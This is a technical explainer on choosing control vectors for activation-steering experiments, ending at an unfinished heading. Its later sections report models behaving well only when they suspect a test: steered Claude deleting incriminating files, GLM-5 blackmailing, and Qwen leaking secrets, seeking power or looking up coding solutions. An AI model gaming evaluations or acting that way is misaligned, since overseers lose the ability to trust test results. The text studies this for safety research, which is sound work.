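They then turned every activation to a fixed cosine with the steering direction and varied only its length. At a cosine of 0.7, keeping the original length multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 151.8, while making the activations 20% longer multiplied it by 83.5. Scores on the target tasks differed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried, so length affected the damage much more than the trait. However, the model was ruined at both lengths. At a cosine of 0.3, the multipliers were 1.71 and 1.69, so length made little difference at milder strengths.

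The usual steering strength c controls the changes in an activation's length and direction together, in proportions that depend on the activation. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation, but a trait vector may not be. Adding a trait vector of length 4 to an activation of length 10 shortens the activation to 8.7 if the cosine between them is −0.5, whereas adding a random vector of the same length lengthens it to about 10.8. Activation lengths also differ between prompts. Their standard deviation was about 8% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 53% in Gemma-2-9B, so the same vector turns some of Gemma's activations much further than others.

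Equal angles and equal lengths do not guarantee equal disturbance. Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and moved the rest of the activation equally far towards either random directions or the directions in which activations naturally vary most. The random directions raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, and the others raised it by 32% to 43%. The samples were very small, but the difference supports the suspicion that random directions disturb the model less than directions it uses.

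### Fluency limits

Researchers often choose the range of steering strengths by finding where the text or the model's general abilities break down. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features (learned directions that correspond to recognisable concepts) of Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 and fell sharply outside that range. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range.

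Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, explain why a usable range of strengths exists. In their theory, which their experiments support, a small steering vector increases the target behaviour in proportion to its length and reduces the probability of correct answers to unrelated questions in proportion to the square of its length. Halving the strength therefore halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. By the same reasoning, a specific side effect may be distinguishable from general disturbance at low strengths but not at high ones, which is a good reason to run the edit and the control at several strengths.

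Researchers could match a control to an edit on fluency by strengthening the control until its text lost as much coherence as the edit's. This would have exposed the mismatch in Jung and colleagues' pilot. The method is too coarse at milder strengths, where two vectors can both leave the text fluent while one changes its content far more. Side effects also occur within this fluent range. In Anthropic's tests, a feature for awareness of gender bias also raised a measure of age bias by 13% at strengths between −5 and 5.

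### Equal change in the target trait

Researchers can also strengthen the control until it changes the target trait as much as the edit does, and then compare side effects. Wang and colleagues adjusted each of several steering methods until the target verb form reached a set probability, then measured how much the probabilities of all other words had changed. Their own method caused less of this unwanted change than five alternatives, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 Small. Developers can use this kind of comparison to find which method produces the trait with the smallest side effects, and can also compare a prompt with an edit in this way.

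This match is impossible for a random vector that does not move the trait. Strengthening it will usually wreck the text long before it produces the trait. Keeping only the random draws that happen to move the trait would not help, because they would no longer be a random sample of directions. Even real vectors sometimes fall short, and Wang and colleagues had to leave out cases where either method missed the target.

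Even when a match is possible, more than one steering strength may produce it. The trait tends to rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, so weak steering and very strong steering can produce the same trait score. The weaker strength is the fairer choice, because the text may already be losing coherence at the stronger one.

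## Random vectors built from real activations

An isotropic random vector points in a direction that the model's activations rarely take, however carefully researchers set its strength. A steering vector is a difference between real activations, so it tends to lie along directions that the model uses. It may therefore change behaviour more than an isotropic vector does, whatever trait it represents. For this reason, stricter controls use random vectors built from real activations.

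### Why isotropic vectors can be too easy to beat

A model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Their variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The direction with the most variance is the first principal component. The second has the most variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

Suppose ten principal components hold half of the activation variance in a model of width 4,096. The difference between two unrelated activations then has, on average, half of its squared length in those ten components, while an isotropic random vector has 10/4,096, or 0.24%. If later layers respond mainly to directions in which activations normally vary, as the small test by Aparin and Gaintseva suggested, the isotropic vector affects them much less than an activation difference of the same length.

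### Five stricter controls

Let v be the steering vector being tested, and let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ be the activation difference for contrast pair i. Researchers rescale each vector below to the length of v, or adjust its strength until its KL divergence matches that of v.

- A *covariance-matched* random vector varies as real activations do. Record N activations xᵢ on ordinary text, subtract their mean μ, multiply each by its own normally distributed random number zᵢ, and add them up: r = Σ zᵢ(xᵢ − μ). N should be well above the width of the model, because the sum cannot leave the space that the N activations span.
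- An *activation difference* is r = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ come from two unrelated texts. Researchers can also average several such differences, as they do for a steering vector.
- A *principal-component* vector is a random mixture of the top k components: r = Σ aⱼuⱼ, where u₁ to uₖ are the components and the aⱼ are normally distributed random numbers.
- A *sign-randomized* vector reuses the original contrast pairs. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap its positive and negative members if the coin lands tails: r = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
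- The *reversed* vector is −v.

These controls can overlap with the real vector v much more than isotropic vectors do. The typical cosine between a covariance-matched vector and v is about the square root of the share of total variance that lies along v. If that share is 1%, the typical cosine is 0.1, compared with 0.016 for an isotropic vector in a model of width 4,096.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

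In 2024, researchers studying which directions most affect the output of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations, learned how much the baseline matters. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Replacing an activation with its approximation changed the model's next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The autoencoders' errors seemed unusually harmful, but Gurnee noted that random points might be a bad baseline because activations are spread unevenly.

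Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that the model was much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to covariance-matched ones, and dropped isotropic directions as a baseline. They also described a plateau around each real activation, where the output hardly changed until a push towards a covariance-matched random point had turned the activation by about 40 degrees. Pushes towards another real activation left the plateau sooner. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, compared 1,000 pushes towards real activations with 1,000 towards random points. They estimated the mean and covariance from 32,000 activations and lengthened every push in steps of 0.5. The sharpest change in the final layer came on average at step 41.1 for real targets and step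 52.5 for random ones.

Both studies seemed to show that real activations contain something important beyond their covariance. But both took the direction from the starting activation h to a target t. Moving along it gives

h + a(t − h) = (1 − a)h + a t

so the push fades out the original activation as it brings in the new one. A steering vector doesn't do this, because it stays the same for every prompt. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced these directions with differences between two activations, neither of which was the starting point. Over about two million tokens, the new directions changed the output less than the old ones, and the gap between real and covariance-matched activations almost disappeared. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post to say that he was less confident in its comparison of directions.

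Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's experiment. The autoencoders' errors again looked unusually harmful when compared with isotropic vectors. Compared with either of the new baselines, they were generally about as harmful as expected, though results varied considerably between layers. Most of the apparent defect therefore came from the choice of control. A steering study that relies on isotropic vectors could similarly attribute effects to a trait when any realistic direction would produce them.

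A stricter baseline sometimes leaves the conclusion unchanged. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether models respond more to directions that represent a concept than to mixtures of such directions. They built 33 concept directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For their strictest baseline, they built directions the same way but without a concept, by averaging 30 activation differences between randomly paired web texts. They turned activations in Gemma 2 9B towards a direction until a late layer had changed by a set amount, and did the same for mixtures of two directions.

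Let a and b be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, each as a fraction of the amount that direction needs alone. They fitted the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

At p = 2, the model responds as strongly to a mixture as to its parts. At a larger p, the mixture needs a harder push. The average p was 2.42 for concept directions, 2.05 for the random differences, and 2.03 for both principal components and isotropic vectors. In an equal mixture, each part must reach 75% of the amount it needs alone at p = 2.42, compared with 71% at p = 2. The effect is small, but none of the baselines reproduces it. The measure also divides each direction by its own sensitivity, which removes the differences in sensitivity that had misled the GPT-2 studies. Studies of side effects therefore need a realistic baseline most when they measure raw changes in behaviour.

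### The SteerCheck audit

Luo and colleagues tested an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using 128 anti-sycophancy pairs. They drew 320 isotropic vectors, 320 from the top eight principal components and 320 sign-randomized vectors, and adjusted all to the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. The score was the gap between the model's logits for the two answers to a forced choice. They fixed the tests and the 1% significance level before seeing the results. The real vector moved the score by 4.23 on average.

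| Family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws above the real vector | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector | Share of draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The p-value is the share of draws that did at least as well as the real vector, with the real vector itself counted as one more draw. For the sign-randomized family this gives (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.0156, which misses the 1% level. The real vector passed against the other two families, with p-values of 0.009 after correcting for three comparisons. It could not have passed in an earlier run with 100 draws per family, because the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

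If the study had used only isotropic vectors as a control, it would have reported an effect nearly twice the control's 95th percentile. The effect exceeds the same percentile of the sign-randomized family by about 3%. Luo and colleagues also required the real vector to beat each family on the items where it worked worst, and it failed against all three. On the seventh-worst of the 128 items, it moved the score by −1.50, in the wrong direction. They had not measured how often this part of the test would detect a good vector, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the vector carries the trait.

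After seeing the result, they regenerated all 960 control vectors from the saved random seed and computed each one's cosine with the real vector. The four sign-randomized vectors that beat the real vector had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. Among the sign-randomized vectors, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. This control's effect came close to the real vector's largely because many of its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

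Even a modest overlap went a long way. When they pooled the three families, vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. KL matching may explain part of this. If the rest of a vector hardly affects the output, researchers have to raise its strength to reach the required KL divergence, and that also amplifies the part it shares with the real vector. Suppose the unrelated part has no effect on the behaviour and, at equal length, produces a tenth of the real vector's KL divergence. If the two parts affect the output independently, the formula for KL matching gives a vector with a cosine of 0.3 the following share of the real effect:

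0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.1 × (1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.71

This is close to the measured 73%, although the pooled families differ in more than their cosines.

The principal-component family also overlapped with the real vector, v. A random vector in an eight-dimensional space has a mean squared cosine of g/8 with v, where g is the share of v's squared length inside that space. The cosine's measured standard deviation of 0.338 implies that g is about 0.91. Most of v lay within the control's eight-dimensional space, so this family was a demanding comparison for the trait.

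Principal components may be a poor control for general disturbance, however, because they could largely miss the directions to which behaviour is most sensitive. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found that these were not the directions of greatest variance. The cosines of the angles between the top 15 directions of each kind averaged 0.077, about what two random sets would give. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the highly sensitive directions held only 2.6% of a steering vector's squared length but accounted for nearly all of its effect on the output probabilities.

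### Why more pairs do not help

The coin tosses are supposed to remove the link between the labels and the vector, but Luo and colleagues show why this link does not fade as the number of pairs grows.

Let u be the direction of the real vector, scaled to length one, and let pᵢ = dᵢ · u be the part of pair i's difference that lies along it. The sign-randomized vector has a component along u of

(1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ

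The signs are independent and average zero, so the products of different signs cancel on average. The standard deviation of this component is therefore rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average of the squares. The same reasoning gives the typical length of the whole vector, rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so its standard deviation is approximately

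A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The two factors of √n cancel because adding pairs shrinks the shared component and everything else at the same rate, and rescaling the vector then restores both. The square of A is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the real direction. For this vector, A was 0.606, so the share was 37%, and the formula's result was close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577.

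If all 128 pairs had exactly the same difference, every sign-randomized vector would be a multiple of v. Before rescaling, it would typically be only about 9% (1/√128) as long as v, because the positive and negative signs would nearly cancel. After rescaling, it would be exactly v or −v, so about half of the draws would tie with the real vector. The more consistently the pairs express the trait, the less the control differs from the edit. Without rescaling, researchers would be comparing the edit with a much weaker one.

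Luo and colleagues simulated this for three sets of contrast pairs at seven layers each. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.979. The approximation gets worse when some pairs have much longer differences than others. All three sets came from two related series of Qwen models. Computing A takes no extra runs of the model, so anyone who uses sign-randomized vectors can report it along with the cosines.

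### What the sign-randomized test can and cannot distinguish

High cosines do not invalidate the p-value of 0.0156, which depends on exchangeability. This is the assumption that, if the labels carried no information, swapping the two members of any pair would produce an equally probable set of data. The real vector would then be one more draw, and the p-value would be the chance of a result at least this extreme. The calculation already counts the draws that point the same way as the real vector.

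The cosines affect what the test can detect. A tested vector that carries the trait may still fail, because many of the control vectors carry much of it too. The failure in the audit is so far only weak evidence against the anti-sycophancy vector. It shows that the vector's average effect was not clearly larger than the effects of control vectors that often resembled it.

Passing the sign randomization test can show that the pairs have something in common, but not what it is. In the anti-sycophancy pairs, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative answer with "Yes". Swapping the answers in a pair therefore swaps the opening word along with the trait, so the test cannot distinguish a direction for honest disagreement from a direction for saying "No".

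Averaging over sign-randomized vectors, as with isotropic vectors, cancels any part of the effect that changes sign when the vector does. Raj also used this control and found an average effect near zero, which would be expected even if individual draws had strong effects in both directions. Subtracting the average removes only the general disturbance from a side effect, so studies should also report the spread across draws.

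### Positive controls

Failing a test is informative only if some vectors can pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran positive controls with vectors that ought to pass. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to continue English text in French, and tested each vector on 512 items against 999 draws per family. The language vectors passed every part of the test in both models. A vector for making text less toxic, chosen as a harder case, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

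These tests used a modified sign-randomized family in which each block of 16 pairs had exactly eight positive and eight negative signs. Whatever all the pairs share then cancels completely, which deals with the extreme case above. But the real vector, whose signs are all positive, can never be drawn, so the usual argument for the p-value no longer applies directly. The value of A calculated for independent coin tosses also doesn't apply.

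The three passes are also fragile. None held when Luo and colleagues relaxed the assumption that both orders of a pair are equally likely. They used a sensitivity limit of Γ = 1.10, which in the usual definition allows odds of up to 1.1 to 1, or a chance of about 52% instead of 50%.

Another check used artificial vectors with a known cosine to the gradient of the anti-sycophancy score to see whether the test could detect weak but real effects. A version of the test with 100 draws per family detected vectors with a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The real vector's cosine was 0.154, so a vector like it could easily have failed that version even though its average effect on the score was large.

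### Reversing the vector

The reversed vector is the cheapest of these controls, since it needs no new data and only one more run. It has the same length as the edit and lies along the same line. Let E₊ be the change in behaviour when researchers add the vector, and E₋ the change when they subtract it. Then

- (E₊ − E₋)/2 is the part that reverses with the direction
- (E₊ + E₋)/2 is the part that stays the same, such as general disturbance

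In the Qwen audit, E₊ was 4.23 and E₋ was −3.90, so the part of the effect that reversed with the vector's sign was 4.07 and the remainder was only 0.17. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, although separate KL matching may have given the two runs slightly different strengths.

The same calculation gives a less favorable result on a new set of factual claims. Luo and colleagues built another vector for Qwen and measured changes of 0.37 when they added it and −0.90 when they subtracted it. The part of the change that reversed with the vector's sign was 0.63, and the part that stayed the same was −0.27, so general disturbance cancelled about two-fifths of the intended effect when they added the vector. The vector did not significantly improve the accuracy of the model's answers.

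Reversing a vector also keeps any component that disrupts the model. Azizi and colleagues found that some of their steering vectors moved behaviour the wrong way, and tried to fix them by flipping the sign. In the four refusal settings where this happened, flipping the sign did 23 to 38 percentage points worse than removing the most sensitive component. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the model refused 68% of harmful requests with the flipped vector and 98% with that component removed instead. Reversal also keeps any content that entered the vector by accident. If the invented warmth vector also contains agreement, then −v contains disagreement, and both effects will reverse.

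Luo and colleagues found a problem of this kind by changing the prompts instead of the vector. They took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They ran anti-sycophancy vectors in Qwen and DeepSeek and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and score, the vectors made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of them, the vectors also made the model favour the correct answer less when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models oppose the user in general, a side effect that would have looked like success in tests with only mistaken users.

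## Steering vectors for unrelated and closely related concepts

Luo and colleagues tried to build vectors against sycophancy but seem to have built vectors for opposing the user. Comparing these with random vectors would not reveal the mistake, because random vectors have no meaning. Some researchers therefore use control vectors built from meaningful contrasts. An *unrelated-contrast vector* comes from two ideas that have nothing to do with the target trait, such as a book on the top shelf and a book on the bottom shelf. If it causes the same side effect as the edit, the side effect is no evidence that the trait matters. A *component vector* comes from a closely related contrast that keeps only one of the differences between the two halves of the original pairs. It helps show which difference causes the side effect.

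### Building an unrelated-contrast vector

Researchers build this control the same way as the edit, with the same number of contrast pairs, the same format, and activations from the same layer and token position. They then match its strength to the edit's by vector length or KL divergence. Like the edit, the control expresses one idea consistently and picks up any bias in the format. For example, if every positive half ends in the letter B, both vectors will push the model towards B.

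A vector from one pair of sentences is a noisy control for a vector averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair's difference contains the intended contrast plus incidental effects of wording, and averaging over n independent pairs shrinks these effects by a factor of √n. Two sentences that differ in a single word also tend to have similar activations, so their difference is short, and scaling it up to the length of the edit magnifies the incidental effects too.

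The sign of an unrelated contrast is arbitrary, since there is no basis for matching "top shelf" rather than "bottom shelf" to warmth. Researchers should run both signs, but averaging the results can mislead because opposite shifts cancel. In the invented warmth example, steering raised agreement with false claims from 20% to 34%. Suppose the top-shelf vector raises agreement to 32% and the bottom-shelf vector lowers it to 10%. The average is 21%, which gives an attributable effect of 13 points and makes the side effect look specific to warmth, even though the top-shelf vector raised agreement almost as much as the warmth vector did.

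It is better to compare the absolute sizes of the shifts across many unrelated contrasts. Using the SteerCheck audit's p-value calculation, researchers need at least 19 contrasts to reach 0.05, even if none of them shifts the behaviour as much as the edit does. This calculation treats the edit as one more draw from the same pool of concepts, so the choice of pool matters. If the pool holds only sentences about furniture, almost any moral or emotional concept might appear to have an unusually large effect.

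### Evaluation awareness in Claude

AI developers have used steering to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers therefore steer the model away from the idea of a test and look for a rise in misbehaviour. The target trait is evaluation awareness, and the side effect they want to measure is misbehaviour. They need controls to show that any rise comes from the loss of awareness and not from the steering itself.

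Anthropic ran this experiment for Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, a public report on the model's testing. Its researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from one pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted each vector at every token while the model responded to 100 honeypot prompts, which are invented situations designed to get a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

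Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test on over 80% of the prompts and misbehaved on none. All 14 vectors reduced these mentions. With most vectors, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without steering.

As controls, the researchers used ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. The controls reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen features did, and none led to a misaligned action. Anthropic takes this as evidence against the idea that any strong enough steering makes the model misbehave. These controls are stricter than isotropic vectors because the autoencoders learned them from the model's activations.

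However, the ten controls matched only the feature vectors in length. The researchers multiplied the four prompt-pair vectors by a common number, which left their lengths unequal, so the controls are not a matched comparison for them. One of these four vectors produced the system card's main example of induced misbehaviour, in which the model deletes incriminating files. A matched control would be a vector from an equally short pair of prompts about something else.

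Ten random features are also a small sample. If a quarter of all features raised the rate of misaligned actions, there would be about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that a sample of ten included none of them. A second experiment gives some further support. Another model acted as an auditor and led Claude through long conversations, starting from 50 prompts. The strongest evaluation-awareness vectors again increased misbehaviour, and did so significantly more than the random features. But steering led to only one or a few misaligned actions on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and to none on a test about financial crimes.

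Controls that use random features cannot rule out that Anthropic's vectors mix evaluation awareness with good behaviour, in which case subtracting a vector would remove both. Anthropic calls this explanation uninteresting and considers it unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to ethics. It also grants that steering may simply have weakened the model's reasoning in the file-deletion example, since the model deleted the files without discussing the decision.

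Anthropic reported a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. Only one vector, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. The other evaluation-awareness vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both misbehaviour and mentions of a test. The steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to look for awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 did not express. In a blackmail test, steering substantially reduced this unspoken awareness, but it remained fairly common.

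None of these experiments can check what the model would have done outside a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not in ordinary use. Steering then made the model act during evaluation as it did in ordinary use. This is a useful positive control for the method, but a deliberately trained coding habit may be easier to switch off than a model's caution about blackmail.

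### The bookshelf vector in GLM-5

In 2026, the Model Transparency Team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's approach on the open-weight model GLM-5. The team used a workplace scenario in which the model could blackmail someone, and added vectors at all layers at once. It also tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not severely impaired the model.

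The control vectors came from contrasts with no link to testing or ethics. One contrasted "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" with "She placed the book on the top shelf". According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent statements that the scenario was a test.

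A reversal like this rules out general damage as the whole explanation, but it isn't evidence that the concept of shelves is relevant in this context. Any direction that overlaps slightly with the directions that affect blackmail will raise the blackmail rate with one sign and lower it with the other, at least at low strengths.

The bookshelf vector also changed the target trait. When steered towards the top shelf, the model mentioned a test more often and did not blackmail anyone. The vector may have affected blackmail by changing evaluation awareness, in which case the shelf contrast influenced evaluation awareness despite being unrelated to it in meaning. The result would then count against the claim that only the intended vector works, but not against the claim that evaluation awareness restrains the model.

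Other results don't fit the simple account that suppressing awareness of a test releases bad behaviour. The effect of a vector could change direction as its strength increased. A single vector could also make the model mention a test less often and be less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention one. Under the simple account, misbehaviour in those runs should have increased.

The team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, meaning good behaviour that depends on the model suspecting a test, but that more work is needed to be confident. The team also tried vectors that changed the test's supposed purpose, for example from safety to capability, without denying that it was a test. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors against evaluation awareness.

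### Splitting the automated-grading vector

An unrelated contrast can show that a side effect is not specific to the edit. When the edit does have a distinctive effect, researchers still need to find out which part of the edit causes it. A September 2026 study shows how difficult this can be even with a carefully chosen contrast.

The researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector derived from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that a script would verify its answer, and the other that a human would evaluate it. They added the vector at every token in one layer. Steering towards script verification made the model more willing to cause a death or leak company secrets in invented workplace scenarios, and less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In text adventure games, the steered model sought power and killed more often but deceived and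 manipulated less. On a set of 100 coding tasks, it tried to look up the solution in the project's history in 15 attempts, compared with 11 without steering and 6 with steering towards human evaluation.

The researchers suggest that the model has different personas for different contexts, and that automated grading brings out a more ruthless one. Readers asked whether other contrasts would have the same effect, such as anxious versus relaxed, human versus robot, or top shelf versus bottom shelf. The researchers agreed that they should run these baselines. They had some early evidence that the difference between humans and machines did not fully explain the effect, because a contrast between two non-humans, an AI grader and a script, also changed some of the behaviours.

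They also tested whether the misbehaviour came from steering towards an automated grader or away from a human one. They built a vector from the difference between prompts that don't mention grading and prompts with a human grader. Steering away from the human grader with this vector did not increase misaligned behaviour in the workplace scenarios, so they concluded that the effect comes mostly from steering towards the automated grader.

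The geometry makes this conclusion less secure. Let a be the difference that mentioning a script makes to the activations, and h the difference that mentioning a human makes. The original vector is a − h. The researchers report that a and h have similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, presumably because both contain the idea of being graded. If both have length one, the length of a − h is √(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63, and its cosine with −h is

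(1 − 0.8) / 0.63 ≈ 0.32

Only about a tenth of the new vector's squared length therefore lies along the original. The new vector mainly removes the idea of a grader, whereas the original changes the grader from a human to a script. Steering with the original could therefore have an effect that steering with the new vector does not.

One reader pointed out another ambiguity. The prompts changed who evaluated the answer, but also what the evaluator rewarded, since the script checked correctness and the human judged overall quality. The reader wrote prompts for all four combinations: machine and correctness (MC), machine and quality (MQ), human and correctness (HC), and human and quality (HQ). Two component vectors follow:

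- evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2
- criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The two differences add up to MC − HQ, the original contrast. Their cosines with the study's vector were 0.66 for the evaluator and 0.76 for the criterion, so the study's vector contained both differences. Vectors for "ruthless versus ethical" and for merely mentioning grading had cosines close to zero with it.

Before steering, the reader removed the part that each component shared with the other. The only other control was one norm-matched random vector, labelled "Gaussian" in the table. The table lists results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3, in that order. The third measure is a score for gaming a stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

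| Measure | Original | Evaluator only | Criterion only | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal action | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Leaking | 0.34 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.48 |
| Gaming the grading rule | 5 / 32 | 8 / 30 | 11 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.881 / 0.796 | 0.876 / 0.832 | 0.863 / 0.825 | 0.853 / 0.857 |

The reader described this quick replication as a bit rushed. The AI model Claude wrote the code, and the reader used 48 tasks and fewer wordings than the original study. The numbers are still a good illustration of how much the controls matter.

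The criterion vector moved the leaking rate by 0.54 between its two signs, almost as much as the original vector's 0.58, while the evaluator vector moved it by only 0.08. But the random vector in the last column moved it by 0.46, so the criterion vector's effect alone doesn't show that rewarding correctness makes the model leak secrets. The random vector's effect is probably not sampling noise. All the rates in the two scenarios are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs each, and a gap of 0.46 is then nearly six standard errors. This random direction does seem to affect leaking, but one draw is not enough to tell how many others do.

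The random vector's average over its two signs was 0.70 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.71 at this strength. The part of the effect that reverses with the sign, which is half the gap between the two signs, grew from 0.08 to 0.23. This is close to what a small perturbation should do, which is to have an effect proportional to its strength and cause no general disturbance.

Lethal action shows a different pattern. Between strengths 0.1 and 0.3, the average over both signs fell from 0.69 to 0.45 for the random vector and from 0.71 to 0.49 for the original. Strong steering in either direction seems to have made the model less likely to take the action with either vector. The part of the effect that reversed with the sign was 0.35 for the original and 0.09 in magnitude for the random vector, so the original differed clearly from the random vector on this measure.

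The clearest result is for gaming the grading rule. The original vector moved this score by 27 points, the evaluator vector by 22 and the criterion vector by 5, while the random vector moved it by 3 in the other direction. Who does the grading seems to matter more here than what the grader rewards. The evaluator vector also had the largest effect on power-seeking in answers to open-ended questions. It raised the score from 19 without steering to 42, compared with 33 for the original vector, 24 for the random vector and 13 for the criterion vector. The original vector may have combined two components with opposite side effects on power-seeking, so that its total effect understated the influence of the evaluator component.

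The random vector changed leaking almost as much as the original did, even though the cosine between them was about zero, so the cosines would not have predicted these results. A low cosine between an edit and a vector for ruthlessness is therefore weak evidence that the edit will not make a model behave ruthlessly.

### Changing the answers instead of the vector

Gao and colleagues used a relabelling test to separate the parts of a contrast without building new vectors. They kept the vector fixed and reassigned the answer letters. Each of their contrast pairs described the same behaviour in the same setting, with one circumstance changed so that the behaviour was taboo in one half and normal or expected in the other. They took the activations from just before the answer, so each vector could contain the judgement, the letter that stood for it, or the row where that letter appeared.

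The table gives the average shift across four models. Each number is the change in the log-odds of the favoured answer over the opposing one, after subtracting the average change from random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended judgement |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
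| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The rows without the original labels show that most of the shift favored a particular letter rather than the answer it labeled. A researcher who tested only the original labels would report a shift of 4.63, which multiplies the odds by about 100 and is much larger than the random control's, and it would look as if the model's view of social norms had changed. An unrelated-contrast vector from questions in the same A/B/C format would probably have exposed the problem too, as the yes/no vector did in the chest X-ray study.

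Gao and colleagues then varied the rows and the labels separately. They combined the six assignments of meanings with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 versions of each question. In all four models, the effect depended more on the label than on the row. A vector built to favour C also tended to favour Z and 3, though less strongly, so it had captured something like "the third label" as well as the letter.

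The effect depended on where the activations came from. When Gao and colleagues took them at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the shift in probability towards the old letter fell by 98%, from 0.218 to 0.004. Building vectors from text without answer options would avoid this flaw, but those vectors may have very little effect. When Gao and colleagues removed the component that carried the letter effect, the effect of the remaining vector did not match the intended judgement any better.

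Relabelling doesn't always overturn the original conclusion. In the test with 108 versions, Qwen followed the meaning more than the label, unlike the other three models. Scores on lettered multiple-choice questions also don't predict what a model will write. Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for Llama 2 models on open-ended questions. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between A and B but did not increase refusals in written answers. For sycophancy, the multiple-choice score moved slightly in the wrong direction (−0.48), while written answers became more sycophantic.

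### A bad control or a true warning

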